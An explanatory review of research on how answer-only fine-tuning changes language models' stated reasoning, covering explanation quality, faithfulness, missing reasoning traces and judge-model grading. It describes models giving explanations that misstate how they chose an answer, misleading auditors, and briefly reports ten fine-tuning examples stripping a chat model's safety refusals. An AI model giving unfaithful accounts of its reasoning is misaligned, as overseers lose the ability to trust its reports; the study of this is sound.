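# How fine-tuning affects the quality of language models' stated reasoning

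## Stated reasoning and training on answer options

Developers often adapt a large language model to a narrower job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that job. When the job is to pick one of several fixed options, as in a multiple-choice exam or in sorting bank payments by purpose, the examples often contain only the question and the correct option. People still ask the fine-tuned model to explain its choices. A small and recent body of research examines whether it explains them as well as it did before fine-tuning.

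Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) published OpenBookQA, a set of about 6,000 elementary science questions, in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* In one question, the task is to pick whether a pair of jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy or a cotton hat would let the most heat through. The answer is the spoon, and the paper gives the reason: metal conducts heat, and steel is a metal.

To turn this into an answer-only training example, a developer gives the model the question and its four options as input, sets "a steel spoon in a cafeteria" as the text to reproduce, and leaves out the fact about metal. Villa-Arenas, Nizamoglu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on OpenBookQA this way in *Anchored Alignment for Self-Explanations Enhancement*. They used the full wording of the correct option instead of its letter, hoping to preserve the model's ability to generate text.

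The test prompt then requires an explanation followed by a choice, a format the training examples never contained. A good reply would say roughly that a steel spoon is metal, which conducts heat well, while denim and cotton conduct heat poorly and cotton candy is mostly air, so the spoon lets the most heat through.

### What fine-tuning changes in the model

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs of input and target texts to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The adjustment makes each target token more probable given the input and the target tokens before it. In answer-only fine-tuning, the target is the correct option or label without an explanation, so for the spoon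 question it is a few tokens long.

In this report, the base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study. It has usually had some training already. Villa-Arenas and colleagues, for example, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights that its developers had trained to follow instructions, so it could already explain an answer on request.

Studies differ in how strictly they train on answers alone. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) used fine-tuning without reasoning steps, which they call "vanilla", for medical and common-sense questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they had trouble raising accuracy with question-and-answer pairs, so they put the written solution steps back in. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained on chemistry targets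 that contain an explanation followed by the answer, so their models had some reasoning to imitate, though not in their usual format. The GSM8K and chemistry results therefore don't isolate the effect of training on answers alone.

All three groups trained their open models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to avoid retraining every weight. Much of a model consists of large tables of weights. LoRA freezes such a table, *W*₀, with *d* rows and *k* columns, and sets two thin tables beside it: *B*, with *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A*, with *r* rows and *k* columns. Their product *BA* has the same shape as *W*₀. For an input *x* the layer now computes

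*h* = *W*₀*x* + *BAx*,

and training changes only *A* and *B*. The number *r*, the rank, sets how much there is to train. For a square table of 4,096 rows and columns, rank 16 means training about 131,000 numbers beside 16.8 million frozen ones, or 0.8%. Rank 256 brings the share to 12.5%. Lobo and colleagues mostly used rank 16 and Villa-Arenas and colleagues used 256, so "a LoRA adapter" covers quite different amounts of freedom to change. Lobo and colleagues also used a variant, QLoRA, which stores the frozen weights in a compressed 4-bit form to save memory.

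Because *B* starts at zero, the model is identical to the base model at the first training step, and subtracting *BA* after training restores the base model. This allows a clean comparison of the model before and after training. However, the term *BAx* is added for every input, so an adapter trained only on answer options is also applied when a user asks for an explanation.

### Explanations on request and built-in reasoning

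Stated reasoning is whatever the model writes as its reasons, before or after its answer. A self-explanation is stated reasoning that the model writes on request to account for its own answer. A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Lobo and colleagues give the example of a boy who has 5 cards and a brother who has 3 fewer. Asked for the total, the model works out that the brother has 2 cards, adds 5 and 2, and answers 7. A short instruction to think step by step is often enough to produce a chain of thought.

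Each new token depends on the text before it, so only reasoning that the model writes before its answer can affect that answer. The self-explanations that Villa-Arenas and colleagues collected come before the choice, so they are also chains of thought.

An ordinary instruction-following model reasons in writing when the prompt calls for it. A reasoning model goes further: its developers have trained it to open its responses with a reasoning trace, a block of working set off by special markers so that software can separate it from the answer. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, built both kinds from a single starting point. Olmo 3 Think learned, partly from examples with long traces, to write out its working before a final answer. Olmo 3 Instruct learned to give shorter and more direct replies with no trace, which makes it faster to use. (They reserve the word "Base" for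 the common ancestor, before either kind of training; a study that fine-tunes Olmo 3 Think further would have Think as its base model in the sense used here.)

Fine-tuning might make an instruction-following model give worse explanations when asked for them. A reasoning model is supposed to produce a trace without being asked, and further training on data that contains no traces might stop it from doing so.

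### Four measures that can come apart

Researchers have measured explanation quality, accuracy after reasoning, faithfulness, and whether the model writes any reasoning at all. A model can lose one of these and keep the others, as the spoon question illustrates.

Explanation quality is how good an explanation is for its reader. Villa-Arenas and colleagues divide it into logical coherence, clarity, relevance, depth of argument and factual accuracy. Suppose the model replies "metal, heat, so spoon". The choice is correct, and the reasoning given may well have led to it, but a reader who did not already know that metals conduct heat would learn almost nothing from the reply.

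Accuracy after reasoning is the share of questions that the model gets right when it writes out its reasoning before answering. This can differ from its accuracy when it answers straight away, as answer-only training teaches it to do. Suppose the model writes that stainless steel conducts heat poorly for a metal, that thin layers let more heat through than thick ones, that a hat is one thin layer of cotton, and that the answer is therefore the hat. The answer is wrong, even though every statement before it is true, the prose is clear, and the answer follows the written reasoning. A strict grader would also mark the argument down for giving thickness more weight than material, so reasoning quality and accuracy are not completely separate.

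Faithfulness is how accurately the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. The spoon is the odd one out among its options, since two of the others have "cotton" in their names and the third is a pair of jeans. Question writers leave cues like this by accident, and Mihaylov and colleagues tested their dataset with a simple solver that looks for the odd one out. A fine-tuned model could pick the spoon on the same cue and then explain the choice by thermal conduction, which would be unfaithful even though a reader would find nothing wrong with the explanation.

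*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, also distinguishes plausibility, meaning how well people think an explanation supports the label, from faithfulness to the model's decision process. Researchers test faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short or replacing part of it with filler, then checking whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer with the reasoning removed, the reasoning probably had little influence, although the answer may also stay the same because the question is easy.

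The remaining measure counts how often the reasoning exists. Twist and colleagues treat a trace as valid if it is complete, has some content and can be separated from the answer. They do not claim that a valid trace is faithful, correct or useful. Suppose a model answers ten questions like the one about the spoon. On three, it writes a sound trace that leads it to the right option. On the other seven, it writes nothing between the reasoning markers but still names the right option. Its accuracy is perfect, and a grader who scores only the explanations that exist sees three good ones and reports no problem.

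### Why the data holds answers and no reasons

The answers needed to train a model often already exist, while written reasons usually have to be produced for training. For example, Lobo and colleagues used medical questions from licensing and entrance exams, which come with answer keys.

In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) study the task of deciding whether two figures in a company's annual report refer to the same fact. They labelled 110,000 pairs of figures with the answer. For 10,000 of these, eight professional annotators also wrote reasons, which two financial experts checked. The other 100,000 pairs have only answers, and Pang et al. call fine-tuning on such pairs the standard SFT baseline.

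Direct measurements of the extra time are hard to find. *ER-Test* (2022) reports that crowd workers took about 141 seconds per item to give a label, 110 seconds to give only a rationale, and about 263 seconds to give both. Adding a rationale to a label therefore nearly doubled the time per item. The rationales were probably highlighted words in the input, which are quicker to produce than prose, so written explanations would presumably take longer. *Threading the Needle* (2025), which deals with explanations for labels on which people disagree, reports that collecting such explanations from humans takes significantly more resources than collecting labels alone.

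Annotators may lack the knowledge as well as the time to write explanations. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (2022) repeats a warning that a person who can assign the right label may still be unable to give a valid explanation, since explaining takes deeper knowledge. OpenBookQA had a similar problem. Its crowd workers had to name a second fact that each question depended on, and Mihaylov and colleagues found these facts so often incomplete, or so distantly related to the question, that they released them only as optional extra data.

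A language model can write the missing reasons instead, with mixed success. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) curated reasoning for 1,500 of its 15,000 items and tried to have models extend it to more, but the results contained invented evidence and gaps in logic that were hard to filter out. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), whose source datasets did not consistently include a full rationale, showed a model the correct answer, asked for a short justification, and accepted it only if the format was right and the answer matched. This check cannot detect a bad argument for the correct answer.

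Answer labels are cheap only relative to written explanations. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) starts from the premise that labels are themselves scarce and costly. But a team with a limited budget will generally get many more labelled items than explained ones, and will train on what it has.

### Who reads the explanations

Wiegreffe and Marasović list several reasons to inspect a model's justifications, including debugging, measuring bias and checking robustness. A student who asks about the spoon instead wants to learn why metal matters, and a clear and correct explanation serves that purpose even if the model made its choice in some other way.

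A rationale that misstates how the model decided is a more serious problem for an auditor. Pang and colleagues also worked on sorting bank transactions into 62 purposes, a task with uses in compliance auditing and fraud detection. When a rationale is required, their procedure ends with a short one citing the decisive cues. If the rationale cited a payment to a tax office but the model had relied on the amount, the auditor would approve a rule that the model does not follow. A better-written rationale would only make the mistake harder to notice.

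Developers read a model's reasoning to help predict how it will behave on cases they have not tried. An unfaithful explanation misleads them, and a missing one leaves them with less evidence. Neither problem shows up in the accuracy figure that teams normally check before deploying a fine-tuned model.

The evidence therefore needs to show whether a model still states its reasoning when training on answer options has made it better at choosing, and how the quality, accuracy and faithfulness of that reasoning change. It also needs to show how much of any loss comes from the lack of explanations in the training data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

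## Why the training objective may not reward explanation

SFT minimises a score called the loss, which depends only on the target text. For a prompt *x* and a target of *T* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*ₜ and on to the last, the loss is

*L*(*θ*) = −Σₜ log *π*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *θ* stands for the model's weights and *π* for the probability that the model gives each target token.

In the spoon example, the target is "a steel spoon in a cafeteria". Counting one token per word, the loss has six terms, one for each word of the target and none for an explanation about metal or heat. Villa-Arenas and colleagues computed their loss this way. Two models that give those six tokens the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one explains well on request and the other writes nonsense.

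Explanation tokens do affect training indirectly, because the probabilities for the next token must sum to one. Making the target's first token more likely makes the alternatives less likely, including whichever token would have started an explanation. Suppose the target has six tokens, and the base model, which usually explains first, gives the first a probability of 0.10 and each of the other five 0.90. The loss is then 2.30 for the first token plus 0.53 for the rest. About 81% of the loss comes from the first token, where the reply becomes an answer instead of an explanation.

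Villa-Arenas and colleagues found in October 2024 that judged explanation quality fell after such training. They suggested that picking a predefined answer does not inherently encourage a model to articulate its reasoning, so the model specialises and its explanations suffer. They offered this as a hypothesis and did not test it. Their wording fits at least three different mechanisms:

- **Drift.** The loss ignores explanation, and the ability changes as a side effect because it uses the same weights as the answer.
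- **Displacement.** Training actively pushes explanation down, because the target puts an answer where the model would have begun to explain.
- **Task inference.** The ability survives, but the model now treats the prompt as a request for a bare answer.

### Drift through shared weights

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed how training on one example changes a model's predictions on another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their result for a single predicted token. One training step of size *η* on prompt *x* with target *y* changes the log-probabilities for another prompt *x*′ by approximately

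−*η* · *A*(*x*′) · *K*(*x*′, *x*) · *G*(*x*, *y*).

Here *G* is the error on the training example, the model's probabilities minus the correct ones. *K* measures how much a weight change that moves the output for *x* also moves the output for *x*′. *A* converts changes in the logits, the model's raw scores, into changes in log-probability.

Let *x* be the spoon question, and let *x*′ be the same question followed by half an explanation, "A steel spoon is metal, and metal". If *K* were zero, training on *x* would not change the model's prediction of the word after *x*′. But the two inputs share most of their text and pass through the same weights, so *K* is unlikely to be zero. The formula doesn't determine whether the prediction will get better or worse. If the explanation does get worse, answer-only training has no direct way to correct it, because *G* contains only errors on answer tokens.

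Ren and Sutherland suggest that some hallucinations come from this kind of spillover, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts from its training response to another. A comparable effect here would be wording from old answer options appearing in explanations where it doesn't belong.

There is good evidence that narrow training affects how a model processes unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, to their originals. It ran each pair on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the differences in their activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its output) over the first five tokens. Amplifying the average difference and adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data. One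 model, which had learned a preference for cats from training on number sequences, wrote a line about "cozy cat coffee" when steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

When the researchers removed the shift, performance on the fine-tuning data fell and performance on unrelated data rose, as drift predicts if the same change helps the trained task and hurts others. However, none of the 33 models had been trained on answer options, and the measure on unrelated data did not assess explanations. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the shift, so its size depends on how uniform the data is, and answer-only datasets are among the most uniform in form.

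### Displacement at the opening of the reply

Training can make a model less likely to explain its answers even when the data contains no explanations. As a toy example, suppose only two tokens can open the reply, one that begins an explanation and one that begins the answer. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and the training target always begins with the answer.

For this loss, the gradient on each logit is the token's probability minus its target value, which is 1 for the answer and 0 for the explanation. The first gradient step, of size 1, therefore raises the answer's logit by 0.90 and lowers the explanation's by 0.90. Repeating the calculation gives these made-up but exact results:

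| Steps taken | Probability of opening an explanation | Probability of opening an answer | Explanation logit minus answer logit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.69 | −0.80 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.81 | −1.42 |

After two training steps, the model usually skips the explanation. A real model has tens of thousands of possible opening tokens, and its training steps are far smaller and change weights instead of logits, but they push the model in the same direction.

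How strongly training pushes the model away from explaining depends on the training prompt. If the prompt asks only for an answer, the base model may already begin with the answer 95% of the time. A step of size 1 then lowers the probability of an explanation only from 0.05 to about 0.045. Displacement should therefore do the most damage when the training prompt would have led the base model to explain. Villa-Arenas and colleagues do not print their training prompt, so it is hard to say how strong the push was in their experiment.

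Whether explanation is "unrewarded" or "penalised" at this position is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrote the SFT gradient in the notation of reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own replies and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. With *y*\* for the whole target, the update follows

E[ (1/*π*(*y* | *x*)) · 1[*y* = *y*\*] · ∇log *π*(*y* | *x*) ],

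averaged over prompts and over replies *y* that the model samples. The term 1[*y* = *y*\*] acts as a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. *GFT* (2026) reaches the same form and calls the reward extremely sparse. On the spoon question, a reply that explains heat conduction correctly and then chooses the spoon earns nothing, because it is not identical to "a steel spoon in a cafeteria".

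When training makes the bare answer more likely, other replies lose probability even if their reward is zero, because the probabilities of all replies sum to one. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) adds that subtracting the same constant from every reward, which can turn an explanation's zero into a negative number, doesn't change the average gradient. Drift and displacement are therefore best distinguished by where they act. Displacement acts at the point where the model could either explain or give the bare answer, while drift changes the content of an explanation already under way.

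Wu and colleagues attribute unstable training to the factor 1/*π*, which grows large when the target is unlikely. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* disputes part of this explanation. In the toy example the factor is 10, but the model would sample the answer only one time in ten, so the two cancel on average and the gradient on a logit never exceeds 1.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) give the best demonstration of displacement in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a model with 13 billion weights, to say whether one sentence follows from another by writing "True" or "False". During training, they tested it on trivia questions, each with a worked example in the prompt. After 300 steps, 90% of its replies to the trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, the share was over 99% for requests to translate English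 into German.

To see when the model learned this habit, Wang and colleagues shuffled the training labels, which kept the two-word format but removed the information about which word was right. At the start of training, the gradients from the shuffled and real data pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1. By step 400, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2. The model learned the form of the reply first and the task later, which is consistent with the 81% in the spoon example.

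This effect is stronger than the toy calculation requires, because the habit spread to prompts unlike those in training. The spread must have come through shared weights, so displacement and drift are not entirely separate. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect compared with the experiments on explanation, because Wang and colleagues updated all the model's weights. They expected methods such as LoRA to preserve more of what a model could already do.

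Some formats for training reasoning models represent absent reasoning as a pair of markers with nothing between them. The loss then includes the closing marker, which takes the place where a reasoning trace would have begun. Twist and colleagues point out that a model can therefore lower its loss by learning to omit the reasoning. Leaving the empty block out of the loss preserved more traces in most of their models.

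Displacement could also shorten explanations without eliminating them. After each sentence, the model either continues explaining or moves on to its choice. If training raises the chance of moving on from 0.2 to 0.4, the average explanation shrinks from 5 sentences to 2.5. The argument would seem shallower to a reader, even though each remaining sentence was as good as before.

### A surviving ability and the wrong task

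A prompt rarely fixes the form of the reply completely, so a model's output depends partly on what kind of task the prompt resembles. One simplified way to write this is

*P*(reply | prompt) = Σ *P*(task | prompt) · *P*(reply | task, prompt),

with the sum running over possible tasks. Suppose the base model puts a weight of 0.95 on "explain, then choose" and 0.05 on "just choose". If answer-only training changes these to 0.30 and 0.70, most explanations disappear although the model's way of carrying out "explain, then choose" has not changed at all. A prompt that signals the task more strongly might bring them back.

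Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, credit Kotha and colleagues (2024) with finding that a different prompt can restore capabilities that seemed lost. Retraining is another way to tell a hidden ability from a lost one. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

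Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model for a single pass on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for models taken from those first 150 steps, and still 96% for the model at the end of the new training. The retraining data contained nothing about the people in the test, so the model must have kept the facts about them. It had lost the ability to apply its knowledge to the task, which Zheng and colleagues call task alignment.

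Something similar happened with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Ten training examples that gave it a new, obedient identity reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99%. An ability to explain might recover just as fast, but neither experiment measured explanations. Recalling a birthday or refusing a request is also much simpler than building an argument.

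Palit and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind such recoveries. They trained a model on two sets of invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers overlapped with those of only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly returned as training on the new people continued, and then declined slowly. In a simplified version of the model, the internal representation *h* of an old fact at first changes at the rate

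d*h*/d*t* = −*α* · *δ̄*,

where *α* is how much structure all the facts share and *δ̄* is the average error on the new facts. The old facts all move in the same direction, so they become unreadable while staying distinct from one another. Subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse in a model trained on synthetic data. Changes specific to each fact kept accumulating, though, and these caused the slow, lasting decline.

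The collapse occurred only when the new answers were concentrated in one part of the vocabulary. Answer-only targets are also concentrated, at least in form. None of these studies tested whether explanation behaves like factual recall. If it does, some of the early damage would come from a reversible shift, and longer training would add irreversible drift.

Two results suggest that the right prompt is not always enough. Wang and colleagues included a worked example of the desired kind of answer in their trivia prompts, but their model still wrote "True" or "False". In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace, only on the decision of whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. With reasoning switched on, the trained model had a macro-F1 score, which weights speaking and silence equally, of 0.367, compared with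 0.536 for the base model. Changing the prompt and prefilling (writing the start of the reasoning for the model) lowered its performance further and did not recover faithful reasoning.

Simple displacement also doesn't explain the prefilling result well, since prefilling takes the model past the point where it would have skipped to the answer. Drift fits the result better, but the result comes from only one model on an unusual task, in which about 13% of the examples call for speaking.

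Wang and colleagues also found evidence against drift. They first trained a soft prompt, a short run of adjustable numbers placed before the input, while keeping the model frozen. They then trained the model with the soft prompt attached, and removed the prompt for other tasks. The soft prompt captured most of the true-or-false format. Without it, the model wrote better summaries than the original mT5, even though its only fine-tuning targets were "True" and "False". Training on labels therefore need not damage a model's writing if the format is stored in a removable component.

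### Reinforcement learning gives reasoning a share of the credit

The lack of explanations in the data matters less when training rewards correct answers instead of imitating them. Suppose a model samples an explanation *e* followed by an answer *a*, and receives a reward *r* of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The policy gradient, which is the direction that increases the expected reward, is

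E[ *r* · (∇log *π*(*e* | *x*) + ∇log *π*(*a* | *x*, *e*)) ].

The reward multiplies both the term for the reasoning and the term for the answer. If the model writes that steel is a metal, that metals conduct heat, and that the answer is the spoon, rewarding the answer makes all of those words more likely. This training doesn't require human-written explanations.

Training on expected reward favours explanation only if explaining makes the model more accurate. Suppose the earlier toy model, which opens with an explanation 90% of the time, is right 80% of the time when it explains and 60% when it answers directly. One step of size 1 on the expected reward raises the probability of explaining from 0.900 to 0.903. If the two accuracies are swapped, the same step lowers it to 0.897. Answer-only SFT cut this probability to 0.60 in one step, and would have done so in either case, because its loss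 does not depend on how accurate the model is when it explains.

An irrelevant or false sentence also gets as much credit as a sound one if the answer after it is right, so this kind of training gives no direct incentive for clarity or faithfulness. It can also fail to teach the model anything. Mendi and Bent used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several replies to each prompt and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. If six of eight replies are right, the right ones score 0.25 above average and the wrong ones 0.75 below. If all eight make the same wrong choice, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Mendi and Bent attribute their reasoning model's lack of improvement to this. The model scored 0.536 before training and 0.520 and 0.549 after two versions of it, and these differences were within the variation between repeated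 runs.

### What each account predicts

The drift, displacement and task inference accounts differ on how often a fine-tuned model will explain, how good its explanations will be, and what would restore them. The table lists each account's predictions when taken alone.

| Observation or test | Drift | Displacement | Task inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model explains on request | About as often as before | Less often, especially after prompts like those in training | Less often when the prompt resembles the training questions |
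| Explanations that it does write | Worse in content | Possibly shorter, but otherwise as good | As good as before when the task is unmistakable |
| Rewording the prompt or adding a worked example | Little help | Helps only if it makes an explanatory opening likely | Restores most of the ability |
| Prefilling the start of an explanation | Little help | Restores most of the ability | Helps as far as the opening signals the task |
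| Leaving the opening of the reply out of the loss | Little help | Prevents most of the decline | Helps partly, since the remaining target is still a bare answer |
| Retraining on a few explained examples | Slow recovery, mostly on similar questions | Quick return of explanations | Quick recovery, including on unrelated questions |

Wu and colleagues propose an alternative to ordinary SFT that would provide a further test. It multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model already gives that token. In the toy example, the first step would then lower the probability of explaining from 0.90 to only 0.88, compared with 0.60 under ordinary SFT. If displacement is the main cause, models trained this way on answer options should keep explaining for longer. On mathematics problems with worked solutions, the method raised accuracy more than SFT did, but the training data already included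 explanations, so that experiment did not test whether the method reduces displacement.

Answer-only training may also make a model's stated reasoning less faithful. It strengthens the path from question to answer with no reasoning in between. When the model later writes an explanation first, it can still use that direct path, which may determine the answer regardless of what the explanation says. The answer should then change less often when a researcher cuts or alters the reasoning. All three accounts allow for this result, so observing it would not show which is right.

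## Explanation quality as graded by a judge model

Villa-Arenas and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether answer-only training harms explanations. They trained a model on correct options and had a larger language model grade its explanations from before and after training. The grades fell on all four datasets, while accuracy rose on three and barely changed on the fourth. No humans rated the explanations, so the result depends on how well the judge model grades.

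### Four fine-tuned models and one judge

Villa-Arenas and colleagues trained a separate LoRA adapter on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each dataset. AQuA-RAT contains algebra word problems, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, LogiQA tests logical reasoning about a short passage, and OpenBookQA is the source of the spoon question. They trained for one pass through the data, which for AQuA-RAT meant 5,000 questions in batches of 12, or about 417 updates. That is a short run, but the mT5 model developed its true-or-false habit in fewer steps.

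The models sampled their words partly at random, so the same question could get a good explanation once and a poor one the next time. The researchers therefore collected 16 replies per question from each model and averaged accuracy over them. The test prompt asked for the explanation before the choice, so the accuracy figures are for answers given after an explanation, although the models had been trained to give only the answer.

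The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model of the same family with almost nine times as many weights. It received the question and one explanation at a time, without an answer key, and returned a verdict on each of five criteria:

- factual accuracy: whether every specific claim is correct
- logical coherence: whether the reasoning runs in a clear order without contradicting itself
- clarity: whether the wording is precise and gets complex ideas across
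- relevance: whether the explanation covers everything the question calls for
- depth of argumentation: whether strong reasoning and credible evidence support the conclusion

A verdict of "excellent" counts 1.0, "good" 0.8, "satisfactory" 0.6, "needs improvement" 0.2 and "unsatisfactory" 0. The score of an explanation is the sum over the five criteria, so it runs from 0 to 5. (The main text of the paper leaves out "good", but the judge's prompt and the appendix both include it.)

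### From scores to a net win rate

For each question, every explanation from the fine-tuned model competes with every explanation from the base model. With 16 from each, that makes 256 comparisons. Let *s*ₙ be the score of the fine-tuned model's *n*th explanation, *b*ₘ the score of the base model's *m*th, *N* the number of explanations per model and *X* the set of questions. The win, tie and loss rates are

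*W* = (1/|*X*|) Σₓ (1/*N*²) Σₙ Σₘ 1[*s*ₙ > *b*ₘ],

*T* = (1/|*X*|) Σₓ (1/*N*²) Σₙ Σₘ 1[*s*ₙ = *b*ₘ],

*L* = (1/|*X*|) Σₓ (1/*N*²) Σₙ Σₘ 1[*s*ₙ < *b*ₘ],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The three rates add up to 1, and the net win rate is *W* − *L*.

Suppose each model generates two explanations for the spoon question. The base model's explanations score 4.0 (five verdicts of "good") and 3.6 (three of "good" and two of "satisfactory"). The fine-tuned model's explanations score 3.6 and 3.2.

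| | Base explanation scoring 4.0 | Base explanation scoring 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned explanation scoring 3.6 | loss | tie |
| Fine-tuned explanation scoring 3.2 | loss | loss |

The net win rate measures how often explanations got worse, but not by how much. With no wins, one tie and three losses, it is −75%, although the average score fell only from 3.8 to 3.4, equivalent to two criteria slipping from "good" to "satisfactory". If the base model instead scores 4.0 both times, while the fine-tuned model scores 4.0 once and 0 once, there are two ties and two losses. The net win rate is then −50%, even though the average score has halved.

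### Higher accuracy and lower grades

Villa-Arenas and colleagues report these results for the answer-only models. The win, tie and loss rates are percentages of comparisons with the base model.

| Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Win | Tie | Loss | Net win rate (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AQuA-RAT | 47.1 | 47.7 | 11.3 | 61.9 | 26.9 | −15.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 76.4 | 81.0 | 9.6 | 54.4 | 36.0 | −26.4 |
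| LogiQA | 41.4 | 45.2 | 14.7 | 39.8 | 45.6 | −30.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 71.7 | 87.4 | 11.3 | 54.0 | 34.6 | −23.3 |

Accuracy rose by about 4 to 16 points on three of the datasets. On AQuA-RAT it rose by only 0.6 points, well within the reported margin of almost 3 points either way, yet the explanations still lost more than twice as many comparisons as they won. Because the explanations got worse even where training did little or nothing to improve the model's choice of answers, the decline doesn't look like a tradeoff for higher accuracy.

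Between 40% and 62% of the comparisons were ties. Among the rest, the fine-tuned model lost 70% on AQuA-RAT, 79% on ARC-Challenge, 76% on LogiQA and 75% on OpenBookQA. The four datasets differ much less by this measure than by net win rate, and the worst result is on ARC-Challenge instead of LogiQA. LogiQA has the lowest net win rate partly because it has the fewest ties.

A tie can mean that two explanations are equally good, or that the scale is too coarse to separate them. Two explanations tie when their total scores are equal, even if their individual verdicts differ. One "excellent" and one "satisfactory" add up to 1.6, and so do two verdicts of "good", so an explanation that gained as much in clarity as it lost in depth would tie with the original. Villa-Arenas and colleagues don't report a comparison between the base model's explanations and a second batch from the same model. Its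 net win rate should be close to zero, and its tie rate would show whether 54% is high.

A finer rating scale might not help much. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared scales on a set of graded conversations. Judges were modestly more reliable with five points than with three, but seven points brought no consistent further gain and sometimes made them less reliable.

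Unlike the accuracy figures, the win rates are reported without margins of error. The 256 comparisons per question also reuse the same 32 explanations, so they provide far less evidence than 256 independent comparisons would. Better evidence for the decline is that four separately trained models all moved in the same direction.

Villa-Arenas and colleagues found that scores tended to fall furthest on the criteria where the base model had scored lowest. The scoring scale could account for part of this pattern. A one-step drop from "excellent" to "good" lowers a score by 0.2, but one from "satisfactory" to "needs improvement" lowers it by 0.4, so criteria that start near "satisfactory" can lose more. The scale could also account for part of the greater decline they report on harder tasks.

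### What else the grades may reflect

The judge is prompted to assess "quality and correctness", including whether the statement accurately answers the question, so an explanation that argues well for the wrong option should lose points. This should have helped the fine-tuned models, which were right more often on three datasets, but their grades still fell. If the judge could recognise right answers, the writing and argument probably declined more than the net win rates suggest.

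However, without an answer key the judge had to rely on its own knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. The effect was largest for models from the judge's own provider or family. Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct may well share mistakes too. If fine-tuning corrected a shared mistake, the judge would have marked the correct answer wrong, which would unfairly lower the fine-tuned model's grades. This is unlikely to explain most of the decline on AQuA-RAT, where accuracy barely changed, unless many answers went from wrong to right and about as many went from right to wrong.

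The judge's style ratings could also be affected by whether it belongs to the same model family as the model it grades. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge in a medical evaluation ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that removing the rubric didn't weaken this preference. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount, though that figure includes each judge's own answer.

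A judge's preference for its own model family could affect this comparison even though the base model and the fine-tuned model are both Llama models. Part of that preference may be for wording that the judge would be likely to produce, a link that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) traces through earlier research. The base model still writes like Llama 3, while fine-tuning may have moved the other model away from that style. The evidence on Llama judges is mixed, though. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges scored their own families too generously, but that Llama 3 8B was harder on its own output. Regrading the same explanations with a judge from another family would show whether this preference affects the grades.

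Length is harder to rule out. Early research on judge models found that they favour long answers, and answer-only training may well make explanations shorter. Villa-Arenas and colleagues don't give lengths or say how they scored replies with no explanation. The scoring matters for deciding between drift and displacement. If 23% of the fine-tuned model's replies had no explanation and scored zero, while the others were exactly as good as the base model's, the net win rate would be about −23%, close to the OpenBookQA result. A general loss of quality could produce the same number. Twist and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by counting missing reasoning separately.

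Weighting the criteria equally can also give a worse explanation the higher score. An explanation rated "needs improvement" in factual accuracy and "excellent" in everything else scores 4.2, while one rated "good" throughout scores 4.0, even though it would help a student more. Villa-Arenas and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights may not suit every user.

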